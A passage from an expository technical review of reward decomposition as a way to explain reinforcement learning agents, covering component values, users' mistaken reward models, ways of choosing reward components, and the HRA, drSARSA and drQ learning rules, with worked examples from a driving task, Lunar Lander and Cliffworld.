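# Reward Decomposition as an Explanation for Reinforcement Learning Agents, and the Effect of Users' Mistaken Reward Models

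## Rewards, action values and what users believe an agent is after

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events in the task, such as a positive number for reaching a destination or a negative one for a collision. Designers often add several of these rewards together and train the agent on the total. Reward decomposition keeps them separate and learns a forecast for each, so a person who asks why the agent chose one action over another can compare the gains and losses it expected from each reward. The separate rewards also help describe people's mistakes, since someone who misjudges an agent or does the task badly may be wrong about what the reward includes.

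### States, actions and values

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Suppose a car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, and a stalled lorry juts into the lane ahead. The state records the positions of the car and the lorry. The car can keep its lane or swerve left. If it keeps its lane, then on the second step it either hits the lorry, with probability 0.08, or arrives. If it swerves left, it takes a longer route and arrives on the third step, without risk. Arriving gives a reward of 100, crashing gives −100, and either one ends the trip. After the first choice, the policy is to drive on.

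Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, and the discounted sum of all the rewards to come is the return. With γ = 0.9, an arrival on the second step counts as 90 and an arrival on the third as 81. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on:

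Q^π(s,a) = E[ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … ], starting from state s and action a.

Swerving is therefore worth 81, and keeping the lane is worth 0.92 × 90 − 0.08 × 90 = 75.6. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest total value, swerves.

Telling a passenger that 81 is more than 75.6 doesn't explain why the car swerved, because the same totals can arise for different reasons. Suppose there is no lorry, but a car that stays in the right-hand lane has a 0.16 probability of being forced off at an exit, which ends the trip with no reward. Keeping the lane is then worth 0.84 × 90, which is again 75.6, so the car still swerves even though there is nothing to crash into. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the same puzzle in a racing game, where an onlooker cannot tell whether the agent swerved to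 get nearer the goal or to miss an obstacle. Erwig, Fern and colleagues write in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018) that a single Q-value "compresses the knowledge about the problem".

### Splitting the reward by type

Reward decomposition undoes that compression. The designer names a set of reward components, each one a meaningful part of the reward, and requires that they add up to the whole:

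R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a).

Each component then has its own component value, Q_c(s,a), the future reward of that one type which the agent expects after taking action a in state s. For any fixed policy these add up too:

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a).

The second identity follows from the first. We replace each reward in the return with the sum of its components, then group the discounted arrival rewards into one sum and the discounted crash penalties into another. Finally, we take the expectation. Expectation is linear, so the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the parts depend on one another, as they do here because a crash rules out an arrival. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivation for a policy that picks its actions at random, but the derivation doesn't depend on the policy being random.

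For the two roads the split looks like this.

| Road | Action | Arrival value | Crash value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled lorry | Swerve | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Stalled lorry | Keep lane | 82.8 | −7.2 | 75.6 |
| Forced exit | Swerve | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Forced exit | Keep lane | 75.6 | 0 | 75.6 |

On the first road, the car gives up 1.8 of arrival value to reduce the crash penalty by 7.2, a net advantage of 5.4. On the second, the advantage is also 5.4, but all of it comes from arriving, so the passenger's question has a different answer on each road.

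The identities hold for any fixed policy, so every component value must describe the same driver. If the arrival value were computed for a driver who cared only about arriving, and the crash value for one who cared only about avoiding crashes, their sum would not describe any driver. Some learning algorithms make this mistake. The identities also don't determine which decomposition to use. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions, and most of them would mean nothing to a passenger.

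Expected reward can be split by time as well as by type. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning break a long task into stages or subtasks, such as getting to the motorway and then finding the right exit, and value each one separately. On the lorry road, a split by time would show that keeping the lane yields 75.6 on the second step and swerving yields 81 on the third. The first figure would include the crash penalty without showing it separately. A split by type would show the penalty, but each component covers the whole future, so the timing is lost. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the two splits "orthogonal and complementary", and an agent can use both.

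### From faster learning to explanation

Reward decomposition began as a way of building agents. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built one agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' values for each action and chose the action with the largest total. Van Seijen and colleagues used a single neural network with a separate output for each reward component, to make learning easier. In one of their tests, an agent gathers fruit on a ten-by-ten grid. The value of the fruit at one spot depends on little more than where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, so it is far simpler to learn than the value of the whole board. They also reported above-human scores on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

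In 2018, Erwig and colleagues used reward decomposition to explain agents' decisions. They worked with adaptive programs, in which a programmer leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning, and had the programmer label each reward with a type. They demonstrated the method on another fruit-gathering grid, where random lightning could end the game. In one position, the total values showed that moving right was best, but not which fruit the agent was heading for or whether lightning affected the choice. Separating the values into nine types, one for each of the eight fruits and one for lightning, showed both.

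A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning agents in general and introduced a learning algorithm that they proved converges to the correct component values. They wrote that nobody had yet studied reward decomposition mainly for explanation, although three of the five had co-written the 2018 paper. They argued for the method partly on the grounds that rewards are often already built from components. For example, the reward for an agent that played the video game *Dota 2* summed more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth, but the agent received only the sum.

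In 2022 MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended reward decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a value estimate, and proposed that designers use it to find out why training goes wrong. Surveys now treat it as an established technique but classify it differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, group it with explanations that draw on the learning process and the structure of the task. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of over 250 papers with a cutoff of 2024, places it among methods that explain a single choice of action. He also lists a 2023 system by Rietz and colleagues that combines it with a hierarchical policy, which breaks decisions down by both reward type and time.

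### The user's reward model

A passenger also has beliefs about what is in the agent's reward. The user's reward model is what a person believes is rewarded and penalised, and by how much. It shapes what the person expects the agent to do and, when the person is also doing the task, how they act themselves. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), illustrate the second case with a small grid that has a reward of 10 in one top corner and 100 in the other. Someone who doesn't know about the 100 will head for the 10, which is a poor move but a sensible one given what they know.

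A user's reward model can go wrong in three ways.

- A **missing component** is a part of the true reward that the user does not know about. A driver cannot see why the navigation system avoids the bridge, because she has no idea that it counts tolls.
- A **misweighted component** is one the user knows about but values too highly or too little. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner is aware that it loses reward for draining its battery, but supposes that the battery outweighs a clean floor, when the designer set it the other way round.
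- An **imagined component** is one that exists only in the user's model. A passenger in a driverless taxi is sure that the car earns more for a longer trip, and distance does not enter its reward at all.

Tabrez and colleagues built their 2019 system to estimate only missing components. They set aside other cases, such as users who include "incorrect or non-existent reward signal", a phrase that covers both the second and third errors. It helps to separate these errors because a misweighted component is part of the agent's reward, so the user and the designer disagree only about its size, while an imagined component matches nothing in the agent's reward.

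### Errors that look like reward errors

People also choose badly for reasons unconnected with the reward. They may have a false belief about how the world works (formally, a wrong transition function), or they may know enough but plan poorly. These causes are hard to tell apart from people's behaviour. In the lorry road example, each person below the first row has exactly one thing wrong, and they all keep the lane.

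| What the person has wrong | Value of keeping lane | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6 | 81 |
| Crash penalty missing | 82.8 | 81 |
| Crash penalty misweighted, at 10 instead of 100 | 82.1 | 81 |
| Imagined penalty of 10 for changing lanes | 75.6 | 71 |
| False belief that the car always clears the lorry | 90 | 81 |
| Poor planning: looks only two steps ahead | 75.6 | 0 |

How to help these people depends on the cause. Telling them that a crash carries a penalty of 100 would correct the second and third drivers. It would not help the one who believes that the car always clears the lorry, because a penalty of any size multiplied by a chance of zero is zero. Nor would it help the short-sighted planner, who already knew the figure.

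False beliefs about the world are common enough to matter in practice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of a driver who skids on an icy road and a player who hits a tennis ball into the net, and cites older research in which people's judgments about projectiles tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. In the paper's own small study, 12 people played a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. A model of the physics inferred from their moves accounted for those moves better than the game's real physics did. Such false beliefs are a serious problem for estimating rewards, because inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods for working out a reward function from behaviour, normally assumes that the person understands the world correctly. When Reddy and colleagues tested such a method on simulated users who had a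 wrong model of the physics, it could not recover their true rewards.

Some false beliefs are more closely related to the reward. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a study of foraging, considers an agent that superstitiously believes independent sources of reward rise and fall together. The agent is right about what is worth having but wrong about when and where the reward appears, so its mistake counts as a false belief about the world.

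A person's reward function is harder to infer when the person may plan poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot be divided uniquely into a reward function and a method of planning. Observing the person in more environments does not solve this, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. The observer also needs an assumption about how the person reasons, which has to come from outside the observations.

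Researchers who estimate people's beliefs do make such assumptions, but different groups hold different things fixed. Reddy and colleagues treat the rewards in their training tasks as known and infer the person's beliefs about the physics. They add that the inference usually becomes too difficult without known rewards. Tabrez and colleagues instead attribute poor moves to the person's reward function. Their follow-up, *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021), states the assumption that the fault lies in the person's reward function, and not in their planning or their grasp of how actions change the world. The conclusion that somebody "lacks the crash penalty" holds only under that assumption. The same method could wrongly reach that conclusion about the driver who believes that the car always clears the lorry.

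Whoever formalizes a task also partly decides what counts as reward and what counts as a fact about the world. The 2021 paper describes a visitor trying to leave a burning building without knowing where the fires are. Its formulation attaches penalties to places, so her ignorance counts as a faulty reward function, though most people would say she lacks a fact. She knows that fire is bad, so her model isn't missing a component in the sense used above, but it applies the penalty to the wrong rooms.

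## Choosing the reward components

A designer can often take the components straight from the reward code. Other options are to base them on properties of objects, ask a language model to rewrite the code, or train a neural network to split the reward. Each method leaves the designer with choices that affect what users learn about the agent.

### Reading components off the reward code

In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning, a small rocket has to land on a pad. The documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, lists these rewards:

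- 100 for landing safely and −100 for crashing
- −0.3 for each frame in which the main engine fires, and −0.03 for a side engine
- a gain for moving closer to the pad and a loss for moving away
- a gain for slowing down and a loss for speeding up
- a loss for tilting
- 10 for each leg that touches the ground

The last four are shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide the agent while it learns. The code in plangym, a software library with a faster copy of the game, calculates a score on every frame,

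S = −100·distance − 100·speed − 100·|tilt| + 10·(legs on the ground),

and pays the agent the change in S since the previous frame.

Juozapaitis and colleagues divided this reward into eight components: the crash penalty, the landing bonus, the two fuel penalties and the four parts of the shaping reward. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the game for agents with several objectives, has only four components. One covers both landing and crashing, another covers all the shaping, and the other two are the fuel penalties.

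Suppose the main engine fires on one frame, which brings the rocket 0.01 closer to the pad (+1), cuts its speed by 0.02 (+2) and increases its tilt by 0.005 (−0.5). Subtracting 0.3 for fuel gives a reward of 2.2. The eight-part split shows all of these amounts. The four-part split shows 2.5 for shaping and −0.3 for fuel, which is correct but doesn't show the penalty for tilting. If landing and crashing are merged into one component, a value near zero could mean either that the agent expects neither event soon or that it thinks both are equally likely.

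Splitting the reward into many components gives people more numbers to read, though the designer doesn't have to commit to one level of detail. Software can learn the fine components and display their sums, but it can't recover the components from the sums. The detail is useful in Lunar Lander, since Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards drove most of the agent's decisions.

### Why one reward has many splits

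The components only have to add up to the total reward, so a designer need not split it the way the code does. There are infinitely many possible splits, and some are useless. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) gives two examples: dividing the reward equally among the components, and putting all of it in one component. These are easy to recognise, but a split that looks sensible can also mislead.

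On the road with the stalled lorry, arriving gives 100 and crashing gives −100. For any number k, we can split this reward into three components. "Trip over" gives −k when the trip ends, however it ends, "safe arrival" gives 100 + k, and "crash" gives k − 100. An arrival then totals (100 + k) − k = 100 and a crash totals (k − 100) − k = −100, so the split is valid for every k. The table shows the advantage of swerving over keeping the lane, using the same probabilities and discount factor as before.

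| k | Trip over | Safe arrival | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.8 | +7.2 | +5.4 |
| 100 | +9 | −3.6 | 0 | +5.4 |
| 200 | +18 | −5.4 | −7.2 | +5.4 |

The car, its total reward and its policy are the same in every row, but the explanation for swerving changes with k. When k is 0, the car swerves mainly to avoid the crash penalty. When k is 100, the crash component is 0 for a crash, and the car swerves because the longer route delays the end of the trip. When k is 200, the crash component is 100 for a crash, so avoiding one counts as a disadvantage of swerving.

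A programmer could easily produce the split with k = 100 by writing −100 for any trip that ends and 200 for an arrival. The choice of k affects who counts as mistaken, because a passenger who believes in a crash penalty is right when k is 0 but has an imagined component when k is 100. The designer can't tell from the rewards alone which description is better, and has to consider what the reward is for and which events users care about.

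### Rewards that do not add up

Some rewards have no additive split along the lines a user would want. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 only if a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged. Let p₁ and p₀ be the punctuality component for an on-time and a late parcel, and let c₁ and c₀ be the condition component for an undamaged and a damaged one. The reward requires

p₁ + c₁ = 10, and p₁ + c₀ = p₀ + c₁ = p₀ + c₀ = 0.

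Adding p₁ + c₁ to p₀ + c₀ gives 10, but adding p₁ + c₀ to p₀ + c₁ gives 0. Both totals are sums of the same four numbers and would have to be equal, so no such components exist.

The designer can keep "on time and undamaged" as a single component, or use two components and let one depend on both facts. With two, the scores depend on which fact earns the reward and which cancels it. If the robot earns 10 for punctuality and loses 10 when a punctual parcel is damaged, a late, undamaged parcel scores zero on both components. If the robot earns 10 for good condition and loses 10 when an undamaged parcel is late, the same parcel scores 10 for condition and −10 for lateness. Threshold rewards are also hard to divide. If a robot earns a bonus once it has collected five items of any kind, the bonus can't be credited to any one kind.

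An example is the final frame of Lunar Lander in plangym's copy, where the code computes the shaping and fuel rewards and then replaces the result with −100 for a crash or +100 for a landing. If the frame described earlier had ended in a crash, the separate terms would add up to −97.8, but the agent would receive −100. The designer can set shaping and fuel to zero on that frame so that the components add up to the reward the agent receives. Gymnasium's description calls the 100 points an "additional" reward, so anyone who used it to split plangym's reward would get the final frame wrong.

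### Components based on object properties

A robot's low-level movements are a poor basis for explanations, because the same move to the left could be the start of picking up any of several objects. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore has simulated robots choose whole actions, such as picking up whatever is at a given point in an image. It ties each reward component to a property that people can see.

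In one task, a flying robot looked for a landing spot. It received a reward of 1 if the surface was within 5 degrees of level and another 1 if the spot was coloured rather than grey. In the other, a robot arm picked up cubes from a table that also held bowls. The shape component gave 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and the colour component gave between 0 and 1 depending on where the object's colour fell in a ranking of rainbow colours.

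On the grasping task, the agent with separate components made the best available choice 90.9% of the time over ten runs, compared with 87.6% for an agent trained on their sum, so separating the rewards did no visible harm. We can't tell from this comparison whether shape and colour were the right components, because Lu and colleagues wrote the reward themselves and both agents received it. They acknowledge that the method assumes the task has such components, and they leave splitting the reward automatically to future work.

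Even a plain name like "shape" can mislead users who take its value as a description of the object. In an example scene that Lu and colleagues gave to ChatGPT, a red cube has a shape value of 0.745 and a blue cube has 0.516. Both earn the same immediate shape reward because both are cubes, so the difference must come from what the agent expects to pick up later or from errors in the learned values.

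### Asking a language model to split the code

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, automated the reading of reward code. Their system uses several copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to answer questions about a trained agent. To split a reward, it works as follows:

1. A "coder" receives the reward function's Python code and a description of the task. It identifies the components, rewrites the function to return a separate number for each, and gives each one a short name.
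2. The system runs the new code. If the code fails, a "debugger" reads the error message and suggests a correction, and the coder tries again.
3. Once the code runs, an "evaluator" checks whether it does what the user asked. If it doesn't, the debugger and coder continue until they succeed or reach a limit on attempts.

Kim and colleagues tried the system on a simulation of four connected water tanks, where the agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at target levels. The reward is

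r = −[100·e₁² + 100·e₂² + ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖²],

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two water levels and u_t is the pair of pump settings at time t. It splits cleanly into three components because the code squares each error before adding. If it squared the sum of the errors, the result would include a term that belonged to both tanks.

Kim and colleagues report reliability figures for other parts of the system, but no accuracy for the reward splits. GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of explanation 96.6% of the time on 90 test questions, or 97.5% when its instructions included examples. In a second test, the system wrote code for ten alternative control policies, seven times each, and the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. The evaluator is described as checking rewards as well as policies, but its published instructions mention only policies, so a split could run without errors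 and still be wrong.

Comparing the sum of the components with the original reward would catch some of these mistakes, but not a misleading name. Kim and colleagues call the third term in the tank reward a "control effort" penalty, and the system's explanations use the same phrase. The formula penalises changes in the pump settings, so a pump that runs steadily at full power incurs no penalty. An operator who takes "effort" to mean electricity use would misunderstand what the agent is avoiding.

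### Learning a split from the total

When there is no code to read, a network can look for components in the rewards themselves. Grimm and Singh trained one to divide the reward in each state into n shares, while a separate policy learned to collect each share. They wanted components that an agent could pursue one at a time. If U_i(π_j) is the amount of component i that the policy for component j collects, training tries to maximise

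Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j).

The first sum rewards policies for collecting their own component. The second discourages splits in which they pick up the others along the way.

Grimm and Singh illustrated the method on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the network gave each corner its own component. With two, it divided the grid into halves, and with three, it grouped the top corners and separated the bottom ones. The user therefore sets the level of detail by choosing the number of components, n. Training sometimes failed. One run put all four corners in a single component, and another put three together. Both runs scored low on the training objective, so Grimm and Singh ran each of their experiments four times and kept the best run.

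A more basic limitation for explanation is that the network multiplies the reward by positive fractions, so every component has the same sign as the total. It could not divide the 2.2 points from the Lunar Lander frame into gains of 3 and losses of 0.8. Users often want to know about such trade-offs within a single step.

Lu, Fryen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reward decomposition doesn't reveal which parts of the state each component value depends on. A chart could show that a driving agent predicts a crash without showing whether it is reacting to a lorry or to a shadow. Their extension learns a mask for each component that picks out the relevant parts of the state. The masked state should contain enough information to predict that component's reward (sufficiency) and as little else as possible (sparsity).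 Different masks should also share little information (orthogonality).

They tested the new method on the Atari game *Gopher*, in which a farmer earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. With ordinary decomposition, a heat map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as a result of the reward rather than causing it. R-Mask, a version of the new method that learns the reward split from the total alone, highlighted the farmer and the gopher instead.

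The masks left out information that the agent used, although the pictures are persuasive. When the agent saw only the masked state, it chose the same action as it did from the full state 84.6% of the time in *Gopher* and 65.8% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, the *Ms. Pac-Man* figure was 88.2%, so making the masks neater considerably reduced the agreement in that game. The paper also reports trouble with rewards that depend on one another, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. The researchers still had to work out by hand which learned component was the gopher reward.

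Naming the components is even harder for the reward models used to train language models, which are networks that learn to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) scores each response on several learned directions and adds up the scores with weights for each user. Suppose a response scores 1 and 2 on two directions, with weights of 3 and 1. The contributions are 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Now replace the directions with their sum and their difference. The scores become 3 and −1 and the matching weights are 2 and 1, so the contributions are 6 and −1. The total is unchanged, as it would be for any response, but the second direction now looks like a penalty.

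The fuel penalty in Lunar Lander has a meaning before training starts, but these directions have to be interpreted afterwards, and none has a fixed meaning on its own. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpreted combinations that stay the same under such changes, mainly the direction shared by all users. They compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence and fluency, derived from contrasting examples written by a language model. Using a different model to write the examples changed the concept directions, and the new direction for "repetition" pointed partly the opposite way from the original. The weights for individual users didn't reliably improve predictions on either real dataset.

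### Checking a split before using it

A designer can test a proposed split on recorded runs. The components should add up to the original reward on every step, including the last. Each component should be zero unless the event in its name occurs, and it should have the sign people would expect. In the lorry-road split with k = 200, the components add up correctly, but the crash component has the wrong sign, so it rewards crashing.

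It also helps to know how much each component affects the agent's decisions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) introduced an "influence" metric to measure this. Components with little influence are candidates for merging. But an agent can respond to an event even when that event's component has little influence. With k = 100, for example, the crash component has no influence on the car, but the car still avoids crashes.

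For that reason, the designer should recompute a few explanations with another reasonable split of the reward. If the main reason for an action changes, as it does between k = 0 and k = 100, users need to know that the explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. The designer should also show a few users only the component names and ask what they think each one covers. An operator who thinks "control effort" means electricity use will misread the chart even if its numbers are correct.

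## Learning a value for each component

Once the designer has chosen the components, the agent must learn a value for each one. These values should all describe the same policy, but not every learning rule ensures this. Three rules recur in the literature: HRA (the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues), drSARSA and drQ. The "dr" stands for "decomposed reward".

### Three update rules

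Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type and arrives in state s′. All three methods then update every component value with the same formula:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q_c(s,a) + α·[ r_c + γ·Q_c(s′,a′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the target in square brackets. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows, which depends on the next action, a′. Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote the three methods as a single algorithm in which only a′ differs.

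| Method | Next action a′ in the target | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | argmax_a Q_c(s′,a), the best action for component c alone | A different policy for each component, which pursues only that component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one | The policy the agent follows in training, including its random exploration |
| drQ | argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s′,a), the best action for the total | The greedy policy |

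HRA amounts to running Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values, separately on each component. The drSARSA rule comes from Russell and Zimdars, who showed in 2003 that subagents reach the best joint behaviour when they learn this way, but not when they run Q-learning separately. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from Kok and Vlassis's 2004 algorithm for teams of agents, replacing the agents with reward types.

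### A worked example

In state s of an example task without discounting, action L gives a reward of 10 of type A, action R gives a reward of 10 of type B, and both end the episode. In an earlier state, s₀, the agent can stop and receive 12, or go on to s for no immediate reward.

Under HRA, going on has an A value of 10 and a B value of 10, because an agent that cared only about A would then choose L, and one that cared only about B would choose R. The total is 20, so the agent goes on, but it receives only 10 because it can take only one of the two actions.

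Under drQ, the agent first finds the action in s with the highest total. L and R tie at 10, so suppose it picks L. Both components then use L in their targets, so going on is worth 10 of A and nothing of B, and the agent stops and receives 12 instead.

| Method | A value of going on | B value of going on | Total | Choice in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 10 | 20 | Go on, receive 10 |
| drSARSA | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | Stop, receive 12 |
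| drQ | 10 | 0 | 10 | Stop, receive 12 |

The drSARSA row is calculated for an agent that prefers L but picks at random on one step in ten, so it takes R on one visit in twenty. The total and the choice of action are both correct here, but the 0.5 of type B comes entirely from random moves, and the agent will never collect it once exploration stops at the end of training.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced HRA's error to the order of two operations. HRA finds the maximum for each component and then adds, while an agent can only obtain the maximum of the sum:

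Σ_c max_a Q_c(s,a) ≥ max_a Σ_c Q_c(s,a).

In state s the left side is 20 and the right side is 10. The two sides differ whenever no single action is best for every component, and the difference can trap an agent. Suppose an agent can either wait or go to one of two goals, each of which is worth 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, HRA gives waiting a value of 9 + 9 = 18 and going to either goal a value of 10, so the agent waits forever.

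Laroche and colleagues saw this in *Pac-Boy*, a maze game with two ghosts and up to 75 fruits. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained with HRA's rule went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it play almost perfectly, but distant fruit then counted for so little that small random errors in the rewards obscured its value. An agent trained with drQ's rule played nearly as well at γ = 0.9 and coped with much noisier rewards.

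Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that acting on HRA's total is generally not optimal. They also tried replacing the maximum with an average over all actions, so that each component's value is computed for an agent that moves at random. The components then add up properly, and in the example they come to 5 and 5. This version did better than the original on their fruit-gathering grid, and their *Ms. Pac-Man* agent also used such values. These values make poor explanations, because an agent moving at random is far more likely to run into a ghost than the real agent. In an early version of the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent, the ghost values outweighed everything else when only a few pellets remained, and the agent struggled to finish levels.

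### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's component values converge, with probability 1, to the component values of the optimal policy π\*:

Q_c(s,a) → Q_c^{π\*}(s,a), for every component, state and action.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent keeps its values in a table, with a separate entry for each component, state and action.
- It updates every pair of state and action infinitely often.
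- For each pair, the learning rates satisfy Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition, but a constant rate does not.

Convergence is easier to prove for the total than for the individual components. Adding the drQ updates across the components gives ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, which has already been proven to converge. Laroche and colleagues also showed in 2017 that the totals under this rule are optimal once they converge, provided every component has access to the full state.

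Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. The usual proof needs each update to shrink the distance to the correct answer, but a component's target depends on the greedy action, which depends on all the other components and can change from one update to the next. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that after a finite number of updates, the totals are accurate enough that the greedy action in each state no longer changes, and every component then learns the value of one fixed policy. They outline the argument and leave the full proof to a longer version of the paper.

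When two actions are equally good, there can be more than one correct set of component values. In the worked example, L and R are both optimal, so the correct component values of going on could be 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. If the agent's preference switches between L and R during training, the components may end up in between, such as 6 and 4. The total would still be 10 and the agent would still choose well, but the chart would show a mixture that no single run produces.

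### Neural networks and Cliffworld

Most tasks have too many states for a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also built drDQN, which adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate action values. Each component has its own network, or its own outputs on a shared one. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent stores each step it takes in a memory, with the reward of each type listed separately, and draws a random batch of past steps.
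2. For each step in the batch, it uses an older copy of the networks, with weights θ′, to find the action with the highest total in the next state: a⁺ = argmax_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′;θ′_c).
3. It sets a target for each component, y_c = r_c + γ·Q_c(s′,a⁺;θ′_c), or just r_c if the episode ended there.
4. It adjusts the current weights θ_c to reduce the squared error (y_c − Q_c(s,a;θ_c))².

The agent periodically replaces the older copy of the weights with the current ones. Choosing a⁺ differently gives deep versions of HRA and drSARSA. The convergence theorem does not cover any of these deep versions, because adjusting a network's weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others.

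The 2019 paper compared the three deep versions on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasures. The reward is −10 for a cliff, +10 for gold, and +1 and +15 for the treasures. The monster's reward is −20 in the text but −2 in the map's caption, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best route follows the edge of a row of cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster.

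Over five training runs, drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA learned the best route, but HRA did not. Because the grid is small, Juozapaitis and colleagues could also calculate the exact component values for the greedy policy each agent had reached and compare them with the learned values. The average difference fell almost to zero for drDQN and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA. This was an easy test for a neural network because the networks had no hidden layer and one input for each cell, so they worked much like a table.

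The component values also showed why HRA failed. In the cell just below the larger treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out, although moving up would have earned a reward of 15. HRA predicted the treasure for every action, but it predicted extra gold for the three actions that did not end the episode. After any of those actions, an agent pursuing only gold could still go back for the gold among the cliffs, and one pursuing only treasure could still move up and take it. The actual agent did neither, which is the same problem as in the example with two goals.

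The drSARSA result is better than the theory suggests. The agent explored on a tenth of its steps, and in a cell with a cliff on one side, a quarter of random moves lead over the edge. Its values there should include an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.25 per step that the greedy policy avoids. An average over the whole grid could hide errors of that size, but they would still distort a display such as the "reward bars" of *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which show each component value of an action as a separate bar.

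Researchers continued to use HRA for explanations after these results. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used HRA to train the driving and *Pac-Man* agents for their user studies, so the bars that participants saw showed HRA values. They checked that an HRA agent learned to drive about as well as one trained on a single reward. This check measured only performance, and an agent can drive well even if its component values don't match what it goes on to do.

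### Positive values for penalties

On Lunar Lander, drDQN and drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe these results without giving scores. The HRA agent either toppled over or flew out of the frame, both of which count as crashes. Shortly before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine, and its component values showed that it was avoiding the penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. The crash penalty probably didn't prevent this because HRA's rule calculates the crash value as if the agent will devote every later action to avoiding a crash. The value therefore stays small until a crash is almost certain.

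The HRA agent also learned very large positive values for some components that Juozapaitis and colleagues regarded as pure penalties. They traced the error to Adam, a widely used optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) that adapts its step size during training. Early on, its steps pushed some values slightly above zero. These values were then used in the targets for other states, and the error grew. All their networks used Adam, so the experiments don't show whether another optimiser would have avoided the problem.

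The paper's main example, the velocity penalty, is ambiguous. In the standard game, this component rewards slowing down and penalizes speeding up, so a rocket that slows from a speed of 0.5 to a standstill gains about 50 points. Unless the paper's modified simulator changed this, an agent that expects to brake should predict a positive value. The fuel and crash penalties are better test cases because they can never be positive.

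In 2022, MacGlashan and colleagues found a milder version of the same error with a different learning algorithm. After their agent had learned to land, its crash values fluctuated around zero and were sometimes positive. They added a constraint that kept the values negative, which did not improve the agent's landings but made its predictions easier to interpret.

### Actor-critic methods

To find the greedy action, drDQN compares the total value of every available action. It can't do this if the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. Actor-critic methods avoid the search, because a trained policy (the actor) supplies the action and the value estimate (the critic) only has to score it. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a recipe for adding reward decomposition to many such methods:

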